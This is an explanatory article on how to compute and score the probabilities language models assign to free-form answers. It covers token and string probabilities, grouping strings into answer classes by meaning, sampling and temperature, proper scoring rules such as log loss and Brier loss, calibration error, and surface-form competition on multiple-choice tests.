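# Scoring Free-Form Language Model Answers by Probability, and Clustering Them by Meaning

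## What probability does a language model give to an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns probabilities to possible continuations and uses them to produce an answer. Researchers who evaluate language models often score these probabilities as well as the answer itself. This is fairly simple on a multiple-choice test, which lists the possible answers and labels each with a single letter. It is harder on a free-form question, such as "What is the capital of France?", because there is no list of answers and a model can word the same answer in many ways.

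Probabilities measure a model's confidence, which matters to anyone about to act on an answer and which a mark of right or wrong on one attempt doesn't show. They also let an evaluator check calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a calibrated model as one that, for example, is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. A low probability can also be a reason to abstain. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), models refused the questions on which their answers varied most in meaning, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose. Probabilities also allow comparisons that need no right answer. If 60% of the people in a survey prefer tea and a model answers "tea" every time, each of its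 answers is unremarkable, but its spread of answers is very different from theirs. Two models can be compared in the same way.

### From tokens to strings

Language models work with tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a token often covers three or four characters, though very common sequences and important words usually get their own token. For example, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) splits "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty".

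At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities depend on the question and the answer so far. Software usually reports them as natural logarithms, or "logprobs". A logprob of −0.69 corresponds to a probability of about 0.5.

A string, in what follows, is one exact sequence of tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

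P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question and s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of the string s. The last token is a special marker that ends the answer, so "Paris" followed by this marker is a different string from "Paris, of course".

Because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and each of these is at most one, long strings tend to have small probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a string probability of about 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although the model was no less certain of any single token. Many researchers correct for this by length normalisation. They average the logprobs instead of adding them, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both strings score 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification.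 The normalised values are also no longer probabilities, since their sum over different strings can exceed one, and Farquhar and colleagues have to rescale them before treating them as a distribution.

### String, answer and correctness

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) imagine asking a model for the capital of France. The model gives the string "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two strings express the same answer.

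The probability of the string "Paris" is 0.5. The probability of the answer Paris is the sum over all the strings that express it, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. An answer class is the set of all strings that count as the same answer to a given question, and the answer space is the full set of such classes, which in this small example has two members. In symbols, the probability of an answer class c is

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s in c.

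Kuhn and colleagues describe a second case, in which "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the three strings in the first case. But the most likely answer now has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the model is almost evenly split between Paris and Rome. The two cases can't be distinguished from the probabilities alone, so somebody has to judge which strings mean the same thing. That judgement depends on the question, because "Paris" means "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital.

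Different phrasings of the same answer therefore split its probability. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses this effect, which is usually called surface-form competition. If a model always answers Paris but spreads that answer evenly over a hundred wordings, each wording has a probability of only 0.01. A multiple-choice question avoids the problem when the whole response is one token (A, B, C or D), because the next-token probabilities are then the answer probabilities.

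For free-form answers, the sum is well defined but infeasible to compute directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ different five-token strings, too many to check for those that mean Paris. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the answer's probability.

The 0.9 for Paris describes the model's behaviour, not whether the answer is correct. Another model could give 0.9 to Lyon, and its answer would be just as probable but false. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method does not detect answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception.

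Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why the two probabilities differ. A model that has learned to imitate text will produce "heads" about as often as people write it in such contexts, which may have little to do with this coin. A model that has learned to give the best single guess should give "heads" a probability of 1, since that guess is right most often. Neither kind of training gives a reason to expect a probability of 0.6. Text is also a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, and people seldom write that a banana is yellow. They conclude that a user who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its output. Their argument is about what training reliably produces. Some models' answer probabilities may still match their accuracy on some kinds of question,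 but this has to be measured.

The probability of the final answer can also be misleading when a model writes out its reasoning first. If the model drops a term halfway through a sum and then writes "so the total is", the next token may have a probability of 0.99 and still be wrong, because it follows from the mistake. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and tests its consequences on three sets of mathematical word problems, using open models of three to eight billion parameters. Scores built from the final-answer tokens alone were markedly overconfident. Scores averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, were closer to the models' real accuracy for every pairing of model and problem set, though in some pairings the margins of error overlapped.

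The 0.99 in that example is the probability of the answer once the model has written that particular piece of faulty reasoning. The answer's overall probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. If the model makes the slip in 30% of its attempts, and reaches the wrong total in no other way, that total has an overall probability of about 0.3.

### Sampling and temperature

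Software usually produces an answer by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the next-token probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws the end marker. Over many runs with the same question, each string appears in proportion to its probability. A hundred runs of the Paris example would give "Paris" roughly fifty times, "It's Paris" forty times and "London" ten times. The share of runs that express an answer therefore estimates that answer's probability, without a list of the possible strings.

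The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If an answer's true probability is 0.9, the observed share is typically off by about 0.09 with ten samples and 0.04 with fifty. Farquhar and colleagues mostly draw ten samples per question, and Nakkiran and colleagues fifty.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one again. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values give unlikely ones more of a chance. Here is the effect on the Paris example, on the assumption that the first token ("Paris", "It" or "London") settles the rest of the string:

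| Temperature | "Paris" | "It's Paris" | "London" | The answer Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

The probability of an answer therefore depends on the temperature. Researchers sample at temperature 1 when they want the distribution that the model itself computes, as Nakkiran and colleagues do. Kuhn and colleagues wanted instead to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their method did this best at temperature 0.5, a compromise between the more varied answers at higher temperatures and the more accurate answers at lower ones.

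Other sampling settings also affect which answers appear. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1, but they apply two restrictions at each step. They keep only the fifty most likely tokens (top-k sampling), and they sample only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9 (nucleus sampling, or top-p). In the Paris example, "Paris" and "It" already reach 0.9 together, so nucleus sampling would remove "London" and every sample would mean Paris. For grading, the researchers draw one extra answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt.

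### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read the full next-token distribution at every step. Companies that offer their models only as an online service choose how much of it to share. OpenAI and DeepSeek have let users retrieve logprobs, but only for the sequence the model produced, not for all the sequences it might have produced, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). Even with this limit, one draw of each string in the Paris example would be enough to read off 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 exactly. Counting would take about 2,500 draws to bring the typical error on the first figure down to 0.01.

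That help is no longer available for several of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature and logprob settings from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning. They can do this in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Reasoning is also always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. The earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1.0, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

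Without token probabilities, an evaluator can still estimate an answer's probability by sampling repeatedly and taking the share of samples that express that answer. Farquhar and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. On open models, where they could compute their uncertainty score both ways, the version based on counts performed about as well as the one based on token probabilities. Counting has an advantage with reasoning models. Each sample follows its own line of reasoning, so the shares estimate the answer's overall probability, whereas the logprobs of the final tokens hold only for the one line of reasoning that came before them.

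## Which probability scores need every possible answer?

Meteorologists developed the first scores for probabilistic forecasts, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). A weather forecaster knows the possible outcomes in advance, such as rain or no rain tomorrow, but an evaluator with a free-form question has no list of possible answers. Some scores don't need one because they use only the probability of the right answer or of the model's top answer. Others do because they add up a term for every answer class in the answer space.

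In the formulas below, P(c) is the probability a model assigns to answer class c, and c* is the class of the right answer. Logarithms are natural. A "loss" is a score where lower is better.

### Log loss and Brier loss

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

log loss = −ln P(c*)

In the Paris example, the strings "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If an evaluator treats each string as a separate outcome, with "Paris" as the reference answer, the log loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Merging the two Paris strings into one outcome gives −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The first loss is higher only because it counts "It's Paris" as a mistake.

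The Brier loss compares the model's whole distribution with one that gives the right answer a probability of 1:

Brier loss = Σ (P(c) − 1[c = c*])² = 1 − 2P(c*) + Σ P(c)²

The sums run over all answer classes, and 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. With the strings separate, the loss is (0.5 − 1)² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. With the Paris strings merged, it is (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.02. For yes-or-no questions, many papers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves the loss, to 0.01 in the merged case. Brier scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

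Both losses are proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, consider using P(c*) itself as the score, with higher values better, but this score is not proper. Suppose that 60% of people prefer tea and 40% coffee. A model that reports these probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that gives tea a probability of 1 averages 0.6. If the score is instead 2P(c*) − Σ P(c)², which is one minus the Brier loss, the first model still averages 0.52 but the overconfident one averages 0.2.

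The sum of squares is thus what makes the Brier loss proper, and it covers every answer. The log loss manages without such a sum. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls this property locality and notes that the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that has it. (With just two possible outcomes the distinction disappears, because either probability determines the other.)

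Locality affects which model looks better. Suppose the correct answer is Paris. One model gives Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, and another gives Paris 0.45 and 55 other cities 0.01 each. The first has the lower log loss, 0.69 against 0.80. The second has the lower Brier loss, 0.31 against 0.42, because it spreads the rest of its probability over many wrong answers. Such disagreements are normal, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. But on a free-form question the Brier ranking also depends on how the evaluator groups the wrong answers. If the evaluator puts them all into one class, "not Paris", the log losses don't change, but the Brier losses become 0.50 for the first model and about 0.61 for the second, which reverses their order.

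Although the log loss uses only one probability, that probability must come from a set that adds up to no more than 1 over mutually exclusive answers. Otherwise, a model could earn a perfect score by giving every answer a probability of 1. The probabilities of complete strings automatically meet this condition, but length-normalised values and percentages that a model states in separate conversations may not.

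Log loss is also hard to estimate in practice, because evaluators usually have to estimate P(c*) from samples and the logarithm magnifies errors at small probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1, ten samples will miss it 35% of the time, and the estimated log loss is then infinite. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) shows that any estimate of log loss from a fixed number of samples is biased, however the formula is adjusted.

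Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate log loss by sampling until an answer matches the reference. If the first match comes on draw K, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1), or zero if the first draw matches. If each draw matches with probability p, the term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected total is Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, which is the series for −ln p. The procedure takes 1/p draws on average, or ten when p is 0.1, and it never stops if the model never gives the right answer. They designed it for simulations of human and animal behaviour, but it should also work for language models wherever an evaluator can tell whether a sampled answer matches the reference. It needs no list of the other answers.

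### Entropy, total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and makes no use of a right answer:

H(P) = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The entropy is 0.94 nats for the three strings in the Paris example and 0.33 after merging those with the same meaning. London has a probability of only 0.1 but contributes 0.23 of the 0.33 nats, so an evaluator who overlooks unlikely answers can miss most of the entropy.

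The entropy over strings can be estimated without summing over every possible string. It is the average of −ln P(s) over the model's own samples, so anyone with access to logprobs can sample some strings and average their negative logprobs. This doesn't work directly for answer classes, because each logprob is for a single string.

Total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare two distributions, P and Q, which might belong to two models, or to a model and a group of people:

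total variation = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/P(c))

Total variation runs from 0 to 1. Silva (2017), in *Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results*, equivalently defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of outcomes. The KL divergence starts at 0 and has no upper limit. It is infinite if Q gives some probability to an answer that has zero probability under P.

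Both measures depend heavily on how answers are grouped. Suppose a second model always replies "The capital is Paris", a string that the model in the Paris example never produces. If each string counts as a separate outcome, the total variation between the two models is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. If answers with the same meaning count as one outcome, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence from the second model to the first is 0.11.

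Shao and colleagues write out the standard decomposition of the log loss. If the right answers follow the distribution Q, the expected log loss of a model with distribution P is KL(Q‖P) + H(Q). H(Q) does not depend on the model, so an evaluator with one observed answer per question can rank models by KL divergence by comparing their average log losses, without knowing either distribution in full. This doesn't work for total variation because, as Waghmare and Ziegel report, it doesn't correspond to any proper scoring rule. The evaluator generally has to estimate both distributions instead.

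Factual questions are easier to score when they have one right answer, c*. Q then gives c* a probability of 1, so the KL divergence reduces to the log loss and the total variation to 1 − P(c*). Both depend only on P(c*).

### Confidence calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N questions into bins by the model's confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins and this formula:

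ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

The sum runs over the bins, and |B| is the number of questions in bin B. Each question contributes only the confidence in the model's chosen answer and whether that answer is right, so the calculation doesn't use the probabilities of other answers.

Even so, grouping strings into answer classes can greatly change the ECE. Suppose a model has the same distribution as in the Paris example on each of a hundred questions, and its top answer is right on ninety of them. The ECE is 0.4 if confidence is the top string's probability of 0.5, but zero if it is the top answer class's probability of 0.9.

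The size of the answer space matters little for the ECE, although Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that both the Brier score and the ECE fail on open-ended questions, partly because the answer space is unbounded. Their own method samples answers, groups them by meaning and uses the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence, so it does not need a list of answers the model did not produce.

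Wang and colleagues also point out that if the evaluator picks the most common answer and measures its share on the same samples, the share is too high on average, because the answer may be the most common partly by chance. For example, if two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the share of the more common one in ten samples averages 0.62. They avoid this by choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another.

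The ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, although its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

The next table shows which probabilities each formula uses and its result for the Paris example. Total variation and KL divergence compare the model's distribution with one that gives the reference answer a probability of 1.

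| Score | Probabilities in the formula | Strings separate | Paris strings merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Right answer | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Brier loss | Every answer | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | Every answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Total variation | Every answer, in both distributions | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | Every answer that Q allows, in both distributions | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Confidence, as used in the ECE | Top answer | 0.50 | 0.90 |

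### Does the answer space have to be finite?

If answers have a maximum length, the number of possible strings is finite, so every formula in the table is well defined on free-form questions. But there are too many strings for any computer to work through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and at most 20 tokens per answer, there are about 10¹⁰⁰. Shao and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, which gives a range from about 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁸. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that enumerating and scoring all possible answers is generally impractical when the answer space is very large.

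Nor does an infinite answer space rule out entropy. Suppose the answers are whole numbers, and a model gives 1 a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/4, 3 a probability of 1/8, and so on for ever. The entropy is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats. (Some distributions on infinite sets do have infinite entropy, but this one is perfectly ordinary.)

The simplest way to estimate entropy from samples is the plug-in estimate, which puts the observed shares into the formula in place of the true probabilities. According to Silva, Antos and Kontoyiannis proved in 2001 that, for countably infinite sets, this estimate converges to the true entropy of every distribution whose entropy is finite. They also proved that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence that holds for all these distributions. An evaluator who keeps sampling will therefore approach the true entropy, but can't know how close the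 current estimate is without further assumptions.

For example, one model might give Paris a probability of 0.99 and London 0.01, while another gives Paris 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ different wrong answers. The total variation distance between them is at most 0.01, and ten samples from either model will all be Paris about 90% of the time. But their entropies are 0.06 and 2.36 nats. A tiny probability can add a lot of entropy when it is spread over enough answers, and a modest sample may include none of them. The second model has a finite number of possible answers, so a finite answer space doesn't prevent this problem in practice.

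*Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the evaluator knows only that the entropy is at most some value h, greater than one, then for any method and any number of samples there is a distribution on which the expected error is at least a fixed fraction of h. The error can be bounded under a stronger assumption, which limits the average of (−ln P(c))ᵅ for some α above 1 and so restricts how much very unlikely answers can contribute. But the bound shrinks slowly as samples are added. With α = 2, its dominant part is proportional to 1/ln n, where n is the number of samples, so it only halves between 100 samples and 10,000.

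Guarantees for finite sets are better when the sets are small. Cohen and colleagues cite results showing that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to d/ln d, where d is the number of possible outcomes. For ten answer classes d/ln d is about 4, and for 10¹⁰⁰ strings it is about 4 × 10⁹⁷, a difference so large that the constant of proportionality hardly matters.

The sampling procedure of van Opheusden and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. An evaluator could draw one answer from the model, treat it as the reference, and keep drawing until another answer matches it. This would give an unbiased estimate of the entropy without a list of possible answers, because entropy is the model's expected log loss on its own answers. The reference falls in class c with probability P(c), and matching it then takes 1/P(c) further draws on average. The product is one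 for every class, so summing over the classes gives an average number of further draws equal to the number of classes. That average is two for the merged Paris example, about 10¹⁰⁰ for the second model above, and infinite for the example with the whole numbers.

An evaluator therefore needs a suitable set of answer classes, whether or not the set of strings is finite. The classes must be mutually exclusive. "Paris" and "a city in France" can't both be classes, or the same answer would count twice and the probabilities could add up to more than one. The classes must also be jointly exhaustive, so that every string the model might produce belongs to one of them, and the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which one. There must also be few enough classes to estimate their probabilities reasonably well from the available samples. Two scores relax some of these conditions.

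### The Brier loss from two samples

Shao and colleagues needed to evaluate a language model that provides no token probabilities. The model predicts a list of numbers that stands for several tokens at once, and they could only learn about its distribution by drawing samples. They found that two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score.

The derivation starts from the formula 1 − 2P(c*) + Σ P(c)². Take two independent samples, x₁ and x₂. The probability that either one of them equals the right answer y is P(y), which deals with the middle term. The last term looks as if it requires the full list, but P(c)² is the probability that both samples are c, so the sum over all c is the probability that the two samples are equal, whatever they are. The estimate is therefore

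estimated Brier loss = 1 − 1[x₁ = y] − 1[x₂ = y] + 1[x₁ = x₂]

The estimate is 0 if at least one sample is right. If both are wrong, it is 1 when they differ and 2 when they agree. In the merged Paris example, the probability that both samples are London is 0.01. Otherwise, at least one is Paris and the estimate is 0. The expected estimate is therefore 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which equals the Brier loss calculated earlier.

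One pair of samples is a poor guide to one question, since the estimate can only be 0, 1 or 2, but the errors cancel out over many questions. Over a thousand questions like this one, the average would typically be off by about 0.006. With more than two samples per question, the evaluator can average over all the pairs. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general formula, which applies to a whole family of scores. Averaging over pairs is better than using the plug-in estimate, which is biased for both entropy and the Brier loss. With ten samples in the merged Paris example, the plug-in Brier loss averages 0.038, almost twice the true value.

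The method works because the Brier loss contains only probabilities and their squares. The expected value of any calculation on n samples is a polynomial in the probabilities, of degree at most n, so two samples are enough to estimate a square without bias. Log loss and entropy contain logarithms, which are not polynomials, so no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate of either.

Shao and colleagues turn the estimate into a benchmark score called BrierLM, which combines the Brier scores for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens. They tested it on conventional language models, where they could also calculate the average log loss. Across models and stages of training, the two measures gave almost identical rankings (the rank correlation was −0.991, negative because a high BrierLM and a low log loss are both good). This is good evidence that the score works for short sequences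 of tokens. But the estimate relies on exact matches, and two long samples will almost never match each other or the reference word for word. For whole answers, the estimated loss will therefore be 1 nearly every time, for good and bad models alike.

The natural fix is to replace "is the same string as" with "is the same answer as". Shao and colleagues do not do this, but their derivation still holds if the new test is an equivalence relation, meaning that every answer matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Such a test divides all strings into non-overlapping classes, which the evaluator still never has to list. The two samples then behave like draws from the distribution over those classes.

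The condition on A, B and C is the one most likely to fail. Suppose someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and it assigns equal probability to 1887 and 1889. A lenient test might match "the late 1880s" with either year but not match the two years with each other. If the model samples its answers from those probabilities, its expected loss is 0.5. If it always answers "the late 1880s", the loss is zero, because both samples match the reference and each other. With this test, the score is no longer proper and favours vague answers.

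### One named answer and its probability

Forecasting questions often have too many possible outcomes to list. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, train models on questions such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model names one answer and states the probability q that it is correct. When the outcome is known, a second language model judges whether the named answer matches it, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" counts as "Geoffrey Hinton". The score, for which higher is better, is

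- 2q − q² if the answer is right, which is the same as 1 − (1 − q)²
- −q² if the answer is wrong

A probability of zero always scores zero. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who would wear the yellow jersey after stage eight of the 2025 Tour de France. Before training, the model's answer was Jonas Vingegaard with a probability of 0.1, which is wrong and scores −0.01. After training, its answer was Tadej Pogačar with a probability of 0.6, which is correct and scores 0.84.

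To find the best q, let p be the true probability that the named answer is right. The expected score is

p(2q − q²) + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q²

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p − 2q, which is zero at q = p, and its second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. The expression also equals p² − (q − p)², so an honest forecaster gets p² on average, and any misstatement lowers that average by the square of the error. Because p² rises with p, the forecaster also does best by naming the most likely answer. Damani and colleagues had already proved both properties for the same formula, which they used as a reward for training models.

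The formula must include the reward for a right answer. Without it, the score would be the ordinary yes-or-no Brier loss on the statement "my answer is right". An honest forecaster with a 50% chance of being right would then expect a loss of 0.25, and one with a 10% chance would expect only 0.09. The safest strategy would be to name an absurd answer and give it a probability of zero. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of loss for the multiple-choice questions in its forecasting benchmark, because it records only the chosen option and the confidence in that option. The paper calls the loss a reduced multiclass scoring rule. This loss is meaningful only alongside the accuracy figures, which the paper also reports.

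Chi and colleagues give no Brier or log scores for the 61 of the benchmark's 345 questions that are about quantities and dates. Chandak and colleagues' score could cover these too, because it requires only a stated confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. The benchmark already has rules for the verdict. For example, a single predicted quantity counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true value.

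Damani and colleagues also show that the log score can't simply replace the Brier term. Suppose the score is one point for a right answer, minus the log loss on the forecaster's stated probability. An honest forecaster with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A forecaster who gives an answer that is certainly wrong, and states a probability of zero, scores zero. A deliberate mistake therefore scores better on average than any honest answer whose chance of being right is below about 65%.

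The score of Chandak and colleagues barely rewards improvement when p is low. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds less than 0.01 to the expected score, so a model in training gains little from finding a better guess on a hard question. This may explain why Chandak and colleagues found that training on the score alone discouraged exploration on such questions. Training on accuracy alone harmed calibration, so they settled on the sum of accuracy and the score.

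Vague answers are a danger here as well. "A politician" would be a very safe prediction for the next prime minister of Ukraine. Chandak and colleagues guard against this by specifying the form of the answer in the question, here the person's full name. The judging seems reliable for such short answers. The two models they used as judges agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks confirmed at least 95% of the verdicts.

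Chandak and colleagues derive their formula from the full Brier score by assuming that forecasters assign zero probability to every answer except the one they name. They admit in a footnote that this is technically incorrect, since a forecaster who gives one candidate a probability of 0.4 must believe somebody else could win. The proof that q = p is best does not depend on this assumption, but the score contains no information about the other 0.6.

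Suppose two forecasters both name candidate A with a probability of 0.4. Privately, the first gives candidate B 0.35 and the second gives B 0.01, and both spread the rest thinly over many other people. If B wins, each forecaster scores −0.16, even though the first thought B almost as likely as A. The full Brier loss would be about 0.58 for the first and 1.14 for the second.

The score also evaluates each response separately. When asked about a contest with one winner, a model could name A with a probability of 0.8 in one response and B with 0.8 in the next, and these probabilities cannot both be right. Damani and colleagues looked for such contradictions by sampling several responses to the same question, and found fewer after training with their reward. An evaluator who scores only one response per question would miss them.

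## Can the evaluator write the list of answers in advance?

The simplest way to get an answer space for a free-form question is to write a list of options, as on a multiple-choice test. The evaluator can then ask only the question and compute the probability of each listed string as the reply, or show the model the options and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If the model doesn't see the options, it may word its answer differently from the list, but showing them turns the free-form question into a multiple-choice one.

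### Wordings missing from the list

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example. The question is "Who barks?", and the options are "dog" and "cat". A model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. An evaluator who compares only the two options picks "cat", although the model gives a total of 0.6 to words for a dog.

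This is surface-form competition again. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an unlisted "PC" that takes probability from a listed "computer". In another of its examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" higher if the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA".

An evaluator can list all the wordings of an answer if there are only a few, but most answers have too many. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) adds up the probabilities of five spellings of "True", with and without capitals or a leading space, and does the same for "False".

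Holtzman and colleagues instead compare an option's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". They call the result domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

PMI_DC(x, y) = ln [P(y | x) / P(y | d)]

Here x is the question, y is the option and d is the neutral phrase. Suppose the question is what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model gives most of its probability to "bathtub", 0.03 to "puddle" and 0.02 to "whirlpool bath". After the neutral phrase, "puddle" has a probability of 0.0001 and "whirlpool bath" 0.00001. The question makes "puddle" 300 times more likely and "whirlpool bath" 2,000 times more likely, so the scores are 5.7 and 7.6, and the evaluator picks "whirlpool bath".

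If "whirlpool bath" makes up the same share of all the wordings for a bath in both contexts, that share cancels out of the ratio. The ratio is then the probability of the whole answer class after the question, divided by its probability after the neutral phrase. The correction therefore penalises answers that are common in general. A class that rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2, so it loses to one that rises from 0.01 to 0.3, which has a ratio of 30. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection, and adds that the ratios can exceed one, so they are not probabilities. An evaluator can use them to choose an option but can't put them into the log loss or the Brier loss.

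The correction often helped with older models. It gave the largest GPT-3 model the best or joint best accuracy on ten of sixteen sets of test questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 58%.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute the correction's gains to reduced competition between wordings, and tested this on a set of questions about causes and effects. They reversed the sentences so that different beginnings ("It was crowded so", "It was 3 AM so") led to the same ending ("the bar closed"). The model then has only one ending to score, so wordings can't compete. All the scoring methods necessarily had the same accuracy on the reversed questions, because they differ only in how they treat different endings. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy on the original questions was 71.9% without the correction and 74.8% with it. Accuracy on the reversed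 questions was 72.7%, so removing the competition reproduced only about a quarter of the gain. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

### When competition can't change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues measure competition directly. For each listed option, they take the probability of its whole answer class and subtract the probability of the listed string. The sum of these differences is the amount of competition. Nobody can compute it without knowing every wording, but it can't exceed the probability that lies off the list:

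competition ≤ 1 − Σ P(listed option)

It follows that competition can't change the chosen option if

1 − Σ P(listed option) < P(top option) − P(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Unlisted strings have the remaining 0.10, which is less than the 0.20 gap between the two answers. Even if every unlisted string meant "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

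Suppose that "puddle" has a probability of 0.35 and "whirlpool bath" 0.30. The remaining 0.35 is much more than the gap of 0.05, so the condition fails. If "bathtub" has just 0.10 of it, the bath's total is at least 0.40 and the evaluator has picked the wrong option. The choice can still be right when the condition fails. If an evaluator lists only "Paris" and "London" in the earlier Paris example, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The gap and the unlisted probability are both 0.4, so the condition narrowly fails, but "Paris" is still the right choice because the unlisted string is "It's Paris".

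The condition guarantees only the choice of option. In the first bath example, the bath's true probability could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, so its log loss could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.43.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU, the listed answers received 3% to 5% of the probability when the prompt included one worked example but no options. When the prompt included lettered options, the letters received more than 97%. The condition held for at most 4% of the questions when the prompt had no options, and for 78% to 100% when it did.

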